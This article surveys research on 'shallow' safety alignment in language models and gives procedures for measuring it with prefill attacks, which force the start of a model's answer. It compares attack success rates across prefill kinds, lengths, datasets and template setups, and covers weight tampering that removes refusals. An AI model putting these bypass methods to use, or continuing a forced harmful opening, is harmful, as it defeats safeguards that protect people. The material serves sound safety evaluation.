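# Measuring the Depth of Safety Alignment in Language Models

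## What it means for safety alignment to be deep or shallow

Safety alignment is the training that leads a language model to refuse harmful requests. Its depth is how far into an answer that training still governs what the model writes, measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Many models refuse a dangerous request almost every time when someone simply asks, but continue a harmful answer if its first few words are already written. Researchers call the alignment of such a model shallow. A model with deep alignment would refuse to continue even after a harmful answer had begun.

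### How a model writes an answer

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

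Every factor depends on the request and on all the answer tokens before it, but not on who wrote those tokens. If a person writes the first ten, the model computes the eleventh exactly as it would have if it had written them itself. Text that someone places at the start of the model's answer is called a prefill, and what the model writes after it is called the continuation.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that a chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the conversation into that sequence, with special markers to show where each turn begins and ends. The sequence normally ends with the marker that opens the model's turn. To prefill, the user adds some words after this marker and leaves the turn unclosed.

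Most uses of prefilling are harmless. Hugging Face gives the example of starting the answer with the first characters of a data record so that the model completes it in the right format. Developers of commercial models have also offered the feature. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles and keeping a role-play character consistent. Claude models from version 4.6 onward no longer accept a prefill, according to a 2026 release note from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can still prefill any text they like.

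### Base models, aligned models and refusals

Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large corpus. They then produce an aligned model by training the base model further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better, partly so that it will refuse harmful requests. For example, Meta's Llama-2-7B is a base model, and Llama-2-7B-Chat is its aligned version.

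A base model can already have some safety behaviour. *MLLMEraser* (2025) shows that the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B refuses some sensitive requests despite having no dedicated safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds safety training to the first stage of training. On one jailbreak test, the resulting base models produced harmful output in as few as 1.01% of cases, compared with 9.89% for an ordinary base model. Comparing a base model with its aligned version therefore measures only the safety that later training added, which may be less than the aligned model's total.

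*SafeSteer* (2026) uses a working definition of a refusal as a response that declines or redirects instead of substantively answering. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two aligned models on the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

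Researchers usually summarize such a test with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the tested model produces harmful output. Qi and colleagues use that name when the test involves an attack and call the same fraction the harmfulness rate when it doesn't. In both cases, GPT-4 graded each output from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

### The definition

Qi and colleagues also gave "shallow" and "deep" their current meanings in the same paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Alignment is shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over "the very first few output tokens", just enough to produce a basic refusal. It is deep if the model can recover from a harmful start.

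These two definitions are not exact opposites, because shallowness concerns where in an answer training changed the probabilities relative to the base model, while depth concerns what the model does when someone forces a bad opening on it. A model could differ from its base version far into an answer and be no safer for it, so evidence about the probabilities is not enough to establish how the model will behave after a bad opening.

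An extreme case from the paper shows how a model can look perfectly safe and have almost no depth. Let h be a harmful answer to request x, h₁ its first token and h₍>₁₎ everything after that. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₍>₁₎ | x, h₁).

Suppose training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives this answer when someone asks for it. If the same holds for every other harmful answer, the model gets a perfect score on an ordinary safety test. But a prefill supplies h₁, so the first factor drops out and the model completes the harmful answer with certainty.

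The same problem arises with less extreme numbers. Suppose one model has factors of 0.001 and 0.9, and another has factors of 0.001 and 0.1. The second model is far safer after a bad start. But on an ordinary test of 330 harmful requests, the first would give about 0.3 harmful answers on average and the second about 0.03, so both would most likely score zero. The test has almost no power to tell them apart, however good the grading is.

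Qi and colleagues say that deep alignment requires the probability of the rest of a harmful answer to stay low after its first k tokens, for every k up to the answer's full length or at least up to some sufficiently large k. They do not say how large is sufficient. Depth in this sense comes in degrees, and a tester has to vary k to measure it.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, later wrote shallowness down as two conditions on the position t in the answer:

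- for t below some early position t₁, the aligned model's next-token probabilities are close to those in the safety training data;
- for t above some later position t₂, they are close to those of the base model.

If a harmful prefill is longer than t₂, we should expect a harmful continuation, because the aligned model and the base model are nearly the same after t₂.

### Why training stops at the first few tokens

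The usual training methods do little to change a model's behaviour past the start of its answer. Qi and colleagues trace this to the answers each method trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people do not naturally write an answer that starts out harmful and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it wrote itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, harmful openings hardly ever come up, so training rarely penalises what follows them.

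Lyu and colleagues add that a base model already tends to continue a refusal or a harmful answer once it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. They took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assigned to each next token. For both refusals and harmful answers, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off.

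Training on an example answer pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with probability 0.99 gets only 1% of the largest possible push. If the later tokens of a refusal are that predictable, nearly all the learning falls on the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this on the assumption that p approaches 1. The probabilities they measured are nearer 0.5, which still leaves half the largest possible push, so they treat the measurements as support for a weaker form of the assumption. The argument plausibly explains why learning favours the opening, but not why it would stop sharply after it.

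### Forcing a base model to open with a refusal

If a model's safety depends mostly on the first few tokens of its answer, starting with a refusal phrase should be enough to make an unaligned model look safe. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving the 330 HEx-PHI requests to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, prefilling each answer with a stock refusal phrase and letting the model continue.

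| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Forcing the Llama base model to begin its answers with the most effective phrase cut harmful answers from about 226 in 330 to about 7, without any change to its weights. The aligned Llama model gave harmful answers 0% of the time with or without a forced opening, and the aligned Gemma model went from 2.1% to 0%, so a few words closed most of the gap between the base and aligned models. Phrases that commit the sentence more completely to a refusal work better. Adding "fulfill" to "I cannot" cuts the remaining harmful answers by about two thirds in both base models. Qi and colleagues suggest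 that text which begins by declining and then does not comply is an ordinary pattern in language, which base models learn in pretraining.

A test that looks only at how answers begin would therefore give a perfect score to a base model whose answers were forced to start with a refusal phrase. A keyword rule can fail in the same way. *SafeSteer* includes one that counts a response as a refusal if it has any phrase on a list containing "I cannot". The rule would count every response from the Llama base model with that forced opening as a refusal, although GPT-4 judged 16.4% of those responses fully harmful. A genuine refusal at the start also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the response will be safe. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage after a long stretch of refusal can make the continuation harmful again.

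The experiment shows that changing the opening would be enough to produce good scores, but not that safety training changes nothing else. To support that further claim, Qi and colleagues rely on two other results. The aligned models differ from their base versions mostly at the first few token positions, and the attack success rate against them climbs from near zero to over 50% as a harmful prefill gets longer. Those models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, but the general claim has persisted. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, citing the earlier work. However, it also presents a model trained to write an assessment before it commits to a decision, and in that model the effect of safety training peaks around the decision instead of at the first token.

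### Depth in the layers and under fine-tuning

In the same literature, "depth" can also refer to position in the network's stack of layers, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from aligned models into matching base models, four layers at a time, and counted how many refusals this restored. Layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six of their searches, which covered two pairs of models and used sets of up to 30 prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports a compatible pattern, in which lower layers process harmful and normal requests similarly and differences appear in the middle layers. Every token of an answer passes through all the layers, so knowing which layers matter for refusal doesn't tell us how many tokens into an answer the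 refusal lasts.

*SafeDepth* (2026) uses two of the same terms with different meanings: "depth" is the number of layers a model runs for each token, and "prefill" is the phase in which it reads the request. When an adaptive model ran the layers it would otherwise skip in that phase, harmful responses on one benchmark fell from 41.67% to 9.6%. This result does not concern forced openings, because the model wrote its whole answer itself.

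Some researchers also use depth to mean durability, or whether safety behaviour survives further training. Open-weight models do badly by that standard. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 of them by altering their weights or internal states. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Identifying and freezing the layers important to refusal also gives little protection. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, located the layers from which refusal could be restored in six aligned models, froze the network up to that point and trained only the layers above on 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates fell from above 90% to 3% or less. On Llama-3.1-8B, freezing preserved refusal after training on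 ten examples, but not after training on twenty-five.

Durability and depth along the answer are connected, because harmful fine-tuning changes the first few tokens most, but Qi and colleagues give examples of each without the other. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful start. It then resisted prefills far better, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety. In a separate experiment, they left the alignment as shallow as before and limited how far fine-tuning could move the token probabilities, with a much stricter limit on the first five tokens than on the rest. After training on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. This protection works only where the model's provider controls the fine-tuning.

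## Choosing the harmful text a model is made to start with

A depth test needs harmful requests and some text to put at the start of each answer. Testers usually take a complete harmful answer and use its first k tokens as the prefill. They decide which requests to include, who writes the harmful answers, and whether the prefill only agrees to help or already contains harmful information. These decisions can change the result as much as the prefill's length does.

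### Three sets of harmful answers

Qi and colleagues built a set called Harmful HEx-PHI, which pairs each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests, covering 11 kinds of harmful use, with an answer. The answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which had been jailbroken so that its safeguards no longer worked.

In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) took both requests and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection that pairs each request with two answers from Llama-family models and labels each answer for safety. They kept entries with "How" or "What" in the request and an unsafe answer of more than 80 tokens. Of the 58,435 that remained, they set aside 50,000 for training data and randomly picked 500 of the rest as a benchmark, C2-Eval.

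Eighty tokens is only a few sentences. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) wanted openings thousands of tokens long. Well-aligned models rarely write that much harmful text, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to be misaligned and gave it requests from four benchmarks, including HEx-PHI. It answered every request harmfully, and its answers averaged 3,592 to 3,819 tokens, depending on the benchmark.

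| Set | Requests | Author of the harmful answers | Prefill lengths tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful HEx-PHI (Qi and colleagues) | 330 | Jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5 to 40 tokens |
| C2-Eval (Xu and colleagues) | 500 | Llama-family models | 10 to 80 tokens |
| Long answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Four benchmarks | GPT model fine-tuned to be misaligned | Up to 2,500 tokens |

If the answers in a set vary in length, the short ones drop out as k grows, so the tester compares different requests at different lengths. The 80-token minimum in C2-Eval prevents this. In the set from Zhang and colleagues, at least three quarters of the answers on each benchmark are longer than 2,900 tokens, so most are long enough even for a 2,500-token opening.

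### Agreeing to help and giving harmful information

The first tokens of a harmful answer often contain nothing harmful. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the first ten tokens are "Of course, I can help you with that." The next ten introduce the topic, and practical details come later. Going from k = 10 to k = 20 on this answer therefore changes the opening's content as well as its length. In a long answer printed by Zhang and colleagues, the whole first paragraph is an introduction that promises a thorough guide.

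The largest comparison of different openings comes from the research institute FAR.AI. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 model configurations, using the 179 requests in a benchmark called ClearHarm. A Gemma model with its safeguards removed wrote most of the openings, five versions of each kind for every request. On six recent models, the average success rates were:

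- 19.6% for a generic agreement, such as "Sure, I can help you with that";
- 47.1% for an agreement that names the topic;
- 73.7% for the strongest kind.

The first two kinds are both single short sentences, so length can explain very little of the 27.5-point difference between them. Length and wording vary together across all 23 kinds, and Struppek and colleagues leave a systematic study of length to later work.

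These percentages are higher than a single prefill would produce. A kind of prefill counted as successful on a request if any of its five versions worked, so the average rate for one version could be as low as a fifth of that figure. The ranking also varies between models. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, none of the 23 kinds succeeded on more than about 32% of requests.

Some depth tests use only openings that agree to the request. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the first 5 to 25 tokens of the agreeing sentences that the benchmark HarmBench supplies for each request. After training with the paper's method, three of the five tested models had attack success rates of 5.5% or less at every length. This is good evidence that those three can back out of an agreement, but much weaker evidence that they would stop partway through harmful instructions, as the definition of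 deep alignment requires. The strongest kinds of opening in the FAR.AI study are designed as attacks, so their success rates measure how well a model resists a particular attack, rather than how many tokens of an ordinary harmful answer it can recover from.

### Which requests to include

If a request is not clearly harmful, a model that continues the answer may be doing what its developer intended, and the test will wrongly count this as shallow alignment. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found many such requests in older benchmarks, including some for medical advice and some for arguments supporting extreme political opinions. PKU-SafeRLHF also has some. One example that Xu and colleagues print from their training data is a question about how to have an abortion without the father knowing, which is legal in many places.

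Other requests are dual-use, meaning that someone could want nearly the same information for a legitimate purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues give an example from the StrongREJECT benchmark, a request for a program that automates hate speech on social media. Without the word "hate", the request becomes an ordinary programming question, and the answer would still be useful to the person who made the original request.

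ClearHarm is therefore limited to requests that are useful only for causing harm. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest categories of request that a model should refuse, chose biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, and had it write examples with a similar mix of sentence structures in each category. The data file is only 33 kilobytes, or about 185 bytes per request, so it is too small to contain long harmful answers. Anyone who uses it for a depth test has to obtain the harmful openings separately.

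Severe requests are not always the hardest for an attacker. Hollinsworth and colleagues found ClearHarm more challenging than StrongREJECT and two other benchmarks. But in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), an automated attack called PAIR succeeded more often on the first 50 ClearHarm requests than on HarmBench, whichever model ran the attack. These findings are compatible because they compare ClearHarm with different benchmarks, but they show how much an attack success rate depends on the requests.

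The severity of the request can affect recovery too. On C2-Eval, Llama-2-7B-Chat turned away from harmful content more often when the request was of medium or high severity than when it was mild. A test made up mostly of insults and copyright violations would therefore make this model's safety alignment look shallower than a test about violence and trafficking would. Technical detail may also matter. The FAR.AI requests are mostly general, and Struppek and colleagues caution that results could differ on specialised ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses one set of technically specific requests, where the information itself is harmful, and one set of broader requests with more explicit harmful intent. Together, the two sets test universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on many different harmful requests) more strictly than either would alone.

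Some models comply with a harmful request even without a prefill, and those cases say nothing about depth. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the compliance rate without a prefill from the rate with one:

P(comply | x, prefill) − P(comply | x).

Near-duplicate requests make a test look more precise than it is. If the true success rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way with 179 independent requests, and about 4 with 500. These margins are too narrow if many of the requests are nearly the same. *The AI Safety Illusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that over 70% of the items in AdvBench exceed a similarity score of 0.9, and that more than 11% exceed 0.99. AdvBench is one of the four benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used.

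### Text unlike the model's own

When someone else writes the opening, it is usually text the model would have been unlikely to write itself, and this can affect how the model continues.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured this effect using entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. Five chat models were given their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. In a comparison across sizes, the difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) at about 70 billion. The experiment did not measure refusals, so it does not show whether an unfamiliar opening makes recovery more or less likely.

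*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also examined behaviour. The researchers asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as independent and blockbuster games, then inserted text arguing for the option that the model normally rejected. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said no for 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never denied writing text that was its own. Recognising an insertion often did not change what the model wrote next. With about 25 words inserted at the start of its answer, it denied writing the text but still followed it in 28% of cases.

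In further experiments, an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models recognised inserted text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual choice. If the same is true of harmful text, using text in a style unfamiliar to the model should distort a depth test less than one might fear. But a preference about games is very different from a refusal. Wang and colleagues could not run the equivalent check on seriously misaligned text because they could not easily get the models to write their own for comparison.

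Struppek and colleagues have more direct evidence that matching a model's style can matter. An opening that imitated the usual reasoning of Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 54.8% of requests, 22.4 percentage points more than the best general-purpose kind of opening. The two also differed in content, so style may account for only part of the increase.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the Llama-written answers in C2-Eval introduce a bias, which is larger for models less like Llama. This can't be the main reason for the differences in their results, since Llama-family models had both the highest score and one of the lowest. They suggest jailbreaking each tested model first and using its own harmful answers, but decided against this to keep the benchmark ready to use. This approach would also make models harder to compare, because each would start from different text and be tested only on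 requests where its safeguards had already failed.

The choice of text depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker can insert text from any source, so answers taken from elsewhere are realistic for measuring resistance to attack. To find out whether a model would recover from its own mistake, the tester needs text that the model could plausibly have written.

### Where the opening stops

Models use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, so the same k can cover different amounts of text. If one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another averages five, a 40-token prefill contains about 160 characters for the first model and 200 for the second. The second model then has to recover from a quarter more harmful text. Testers can avoid this problem by cutting each answer after the same word for every model, and they can still report how many tokens each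 model received. Wang and colleagues set the length of their inserted openings in words.

Where the cut falls within a sentence also matters. C2-Eval cuts at fixed token counts, often in mid-sentence. In the earlier example, Llama-2-7B-Chat added a warning after four of the eight openings, and each warning began a new sentence. Xu and colleagues examined only the first 32 tokens of each continuation. If a cut comes early in a long sentence, the model may use most of those tokens to finish the sentence, and a correction just after it will not be counted.

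Training can favour one way of cutting off the harmful text over another. Xu and colleagues turned the 50,000 entries they had set aside into C2-Syn, a training set in which the harmful text stops at punctuation marks. Qi and colleagues trained their model to refuse after an arbitrary number of harmful tokens, even where this left the text incoherent. A test that uses only one kind of cut could unfairly favour the model trained on that kind.

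### Leakage and storage

A model may do well on a depth test because it has trained on very similar text. C2-Syn and C2-Eval have no entries in common, but they come from the same filtered collection and their harmful answers have the same authors. Improvement on C2-Eval after training on C2-Syn may therefore overstate how well the model would do on other harmful text.

Reusing a test set for training is a more serious problem. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* describes models trained on 23 prefills for each ClearHarm request. Hollinsworth and colleagues intended ClearHarm for evaluation, and it is no longer an unseen test for those models. *INSEP* (2026) avoids one form of leakage by training on a pool of 86 agreeing openings and testing on different ones.

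Test openings can also overlap with training openings in length. Qi and colleagues trained their more deeply aligned model on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on openings of 5 to 40 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained by this method refused only about 40% of the time when the opening was 500 tokens long.

Keeping a test set private reduces leakage and also limits access to the harmful answers, which may contain usable instructions. Researchers have handled publication in several ways:

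- Zhang and colleagues published statistics on the length of their answers but withheld the method that produced them.
- *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) accompanies a public set of 537 conversations, from which sensitive and export-controlled information was removed before release.
- *JBRL robustness eval*, a dataset that includes successful harmful answers to ClearHarm requests, requires users to share their contact details and agree to use it only for evaluating and improving safety.

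An agreement of this kind discourages misuse but cannot prevent someone from copying the files once they have access.

### A procedure for building a set

1. Decide whether the test is about attackers or about recovery from the model's own mistakes, and choose the authors of the harmful answers accordingly. To compare several models, give them all the same answers, and use at least two authors to see how much authorship matters.
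2. Collect a few hundred requests that are useful only for causing harm. Include both general and technically specific ones, label their severity and remove near-duplicates.
3. Run every request without a prefill and record how often each model complies.
4. Obtain a complete harmful answer to each request, longer than the longest planned opening. Drop any request without one, so that the same requests remain at every length.
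5. Have a trained reader mark where each answer first agrees, first names the topic and first gives harmful information. Let readers stop at any time, as Xu and colleagues did when people checked their training data.
6. Cut the answers after the same words for every model, and record k for each tokenizer. Make a second version of each opening that stops at the nearest sentence end.
7. Inspect the exact input that reaches the model. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to earlier messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned those messages.
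8. Prepare harmless requests with openings of similar length and style, to check whether prefilling disrupts ordinary answers. Struppek and colleagues did this with mathematics and science questions.
9. Keep some requests, authors and lengths out of all training data. Store the harmful answers in encrypted form with a record of who has access, and publish the selection rules, the authors and the distribution of lengths.

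## Measuring harmful output as the forced start gets longer

Once the requests and harmful answers are ready, a tester can measure the attack success rate at different prefill lengths k and plot the results as a depth curve. The curve rises steeply within the first few tokens if the model's alignment is shallow and stays low if it is deep.

### The procedure

1. Choose the values of k, including 0. Fix the system prompt, the sampling settings and the maximum length of a continuation for the whole run.
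2. Take the first k tokens of each harmful answer.
3. Place them directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and leave the turn unclosed.
4. Let the model write n continuations.
5. Judge whether each continuation is harmful, by the same rule at every length.
6. Calculate the attack success rate and move on to the next k.

For N requests, the rate at length k is

ASR(k) = (1 / Nn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ(k),

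where Jᵢⱼ(k) is 1 if continuation j for request i is harmful, and 0 if it is not.

At k = 0 there is no prefill, so the test measures the model's ordinary rate of harmful output. This baseline should come from the same run as the other lengths. Qi and colleagues report two rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat without an attack, 0% in one experiment and 1.5% in another. Even this small gap matters, because their more deeply aligned version of the model scored only 2.8% at k = 5. The prefill would account for all of that rate with the 0% baseline, but less than half with the 1.5% baseline.

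### Choosing the lengths

Qi and colleagues tested forced starts of 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens. Nearly three quarters of the rise between 0 and 40 tokens had happened by 5, so the curve is steepest where they have no measurements. Adding k = 1, 2 and 3 would fill this gap. The curve changes slowly at greater lengths, so roughly doubling k each time is enough there.

A reasonable grid is 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. With 330 requests and three samples each, these 13 lengths require 12,870 continuations. If that is too many, it is better to drop some of the middle values than the largest ones, as the results below show.

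### Sampling settings and number of samples

Temperature and top-p control how random the choice of each token is. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Top-p limits the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Qi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6.

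A low top-p can hide harmful continuations. Suppose that after some prefill the next token starts a refusal with probability 0.65 and continues the harmful answer with probability 0.35. With top-p at 0.6, the refusal token reaches the threshold by itself, so the software always picks it. With top-p at 1, about a third of the samples would continue the harmful answer. Repeating the measurement at a few prefill lengths with top-p set to 1 would reveal the difference.

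Struppek and colleagues used each model's default settings instead. This is closer to how people run the models, but differences between models may then be partly due to their settings.

Taking more samples per request makes the result more precise only up to a point. If pᵢ is the probability of a harmful continuation for request i, the variance of the estimated rate is approximately

Var(pᵢ) / N + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (Nn).

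Increasing n shrinks only the second term. Qi and colleagues ran their test three times, and the standard deviation between runs was never more than 2.5 percentage points. But when the rate is near 50%, the choice of 330 requests alone can give a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. Comparisons between lengths are more precise because every length uses the same requests.

The tester also has to decide whether to average over the samples or to count a request as a success if any sample is harmful. If each sample is independently harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful sample in n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 2%, this is about 10% with five samples and 90% with 115.

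Struppek and colleagues made 115 prefilled attempts on each request, so as a baseline they also submitted each request 115 times without a prefill. Without prefilling, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Prefilling could therefore have raised that model's success rate over all 115 attempts by at most 17 percentage points. Comparing the 115 prefilled attempts with a single query without a prefill would have made the effect of prefilling look much larger.

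Qi and colleagues found a similar result for Llama-2-7B-Chat. With no prefill, they tried dozens of sampling settings on each request and kept the most harmful output. The attack success rate was 54.9%, close to the rate for a 20-token or 40-token prefill with ordinary sampling. The number of samples and the rule for combining them therefore have to be the same at every k.

### The system prompt

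Qi and colleagues left the system prompt empty in their prefill tests because this generally raises the attack success rate. Llama-2's official system prompt emphasises safety, so including it would probably have lowered the curve.

An empty prompt suits a test of an open-weight model, because anyone running the model can delete the prompt. For a model that people can use only through a company's product, the tester should include the company's prompt. Running both versions would show how much of the safety comes from the prompt.

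### Template errors

The most damaging mistake is to close the assistant's turn after the prefill and open a new one, which some software does automatically when it receives an assistant message. The model then generates its next token right after an opening marker, where safety training has the most effect, and it often refuses.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately insert the marker again after the harmful opening as a defence. After a 500-token opening, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time without the second marker and between 79% and 94% of the time with it, depending on the benchmark. They could reach Claude Sonnet 4 only through Anthropic's API, so they added an extra assistant message after the prefill instead, and refusals returned to at least 90% at every prefill length. If a tester's template inserted the marker by mistake, a shallow model could appear deeper than one specially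 trained to recover.

Leaving out the opening marker should have the opposite effect, if Zhang and colleagues are right that safety training ties refusals to it.

Models that reason before answering put their reasoning and final answer in separate places, so the tester has to know which one contains the prefill. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, Struppek and colleagues' main comparison left the reasoning empty and put the prefill in the final answer.

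A less obvious error comes from converting the k tokens back into text and tokenizing it again. The last few characters may then form different tokens, which changes k and can change the continuation. Passing the token IDs directly to the model avoids this.

Testers can quickly catch most of these errors by prefilling the first half of a harmless sentence and reading the model's output. If the model finishes the sentence, the turn is probably still open. If it begins with a greeting or a new sentence, the software has probably closed the turn.

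### Results up to 40 tokens

Qi and colleagues ran the sweep on Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after training it to return to a refusal from a harmful start.

| Prefill length (k) | Original model, attack success rate | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

A five-token prefill raised the original model's harmful answers from almost none to about 139 in 330. Doubling the prefill from 20 tokens to 40 added less than one percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. The judge counted only answers with the highest harm score, so the 43% not counted as harmful at these lengths were not necessarily refusals.

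The trained model's rates are far lower at every length. Qi and colleagues trained it on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. They trained it to refuse immediately half the time and after a harmful opening of 1 to 100 tokens the other half, with every length equally likely.

None of the 256 training requests came from HEx-PHI, and a jailbroken Llama model wrote the harmful answers for training, while GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote those for the test. The improvement therefore carried over to new requests and another model's text. But the sweep only covered lengths within the range used in training, so these results can't show whether the model had learned to stop harmful answers in general or only near the beginning.

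An attacker can also get harmful continuations from a model that rarely produces them under ordinary sampling. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* reports that models with this kind of training still have harmful tokens among the 20 most likely at each step, and that an attacker who chooses the tokens can use them.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tests a shorter range of forced starts, from 5 to 25 tokens, on five models. The paper's training method cut the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. But Llama3-8B still had rates between 83.5% and 87.5% after the training, which account for nearly four fifths of the sum of the five models' rates. Its rate barely changes with the length of the forced start, perhaps because even the longer openings only agree to the request.

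### Results up to 2,500 tokens

Zhang and colleagues extended the sweep to 2,500 tokens and measured the refusal rate, the share of continuations with a refusal phrase in the first 50 tokens. A continuation can be harmless without containing such a phrase, so the refusal rate is not the reverse of the attack success rate, and their curves should not be joined to those of Qi and colleagues.

On AdvBench, refusal rates for several models, including OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss, fell from about 100% with no prefill to below 10% with a 25-token prefill. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens and dropped to between 0% and 15% with longer prefills.

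At 500 tokens, they compared the ordinary Gemma-2-9B with a version that had been through the recovery training of Qi and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B, refusal rate | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |

The average for the trained version is 55.6%, but Zhang and colleagues report a refusal rate of about 40% for this kind of training at 500 tokens in the text of the paper, and they do not explain the difference. They tested two models with recovery training, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B. If the 40% is an average over both, Llama-2-7B refused only about 24% of the time. For Gemma-2-9B itself, the range of 47% to 61% is the figure to use.

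An attacker gains little from the longest openings, because someone who already has 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer has most of that answer. Short openings matter more. In some of the examples that Zhang and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than 4,000 tokens after an opening of only 100 to 200. The long openings are mainly useful for testing whether safety training has taught a model to recognise harm wherever it occurs.

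### Testing beyond the trained depth

The trained version of Gemma-2-9B refused about 90% of the time with a 100-token opening, but 55.6% of the time with a 500-token opening. Testing only up to 100 tokens, the maximum length in the training method, would not have revealed this drop.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Gemma, recovery training partly carried over to attacker openings longer than those used in training. At five times the trained length, the recovery-trained model still refused more than half the time, while the ordinary version almost never did. The researchers describe an arms race in which refusals collapse once openings exceed the trained length, but these figures show a less abrupt decline.

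Lyu and colleagues provide a separate check. They trained three models to refuse after harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens and tested them at up to 100. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |

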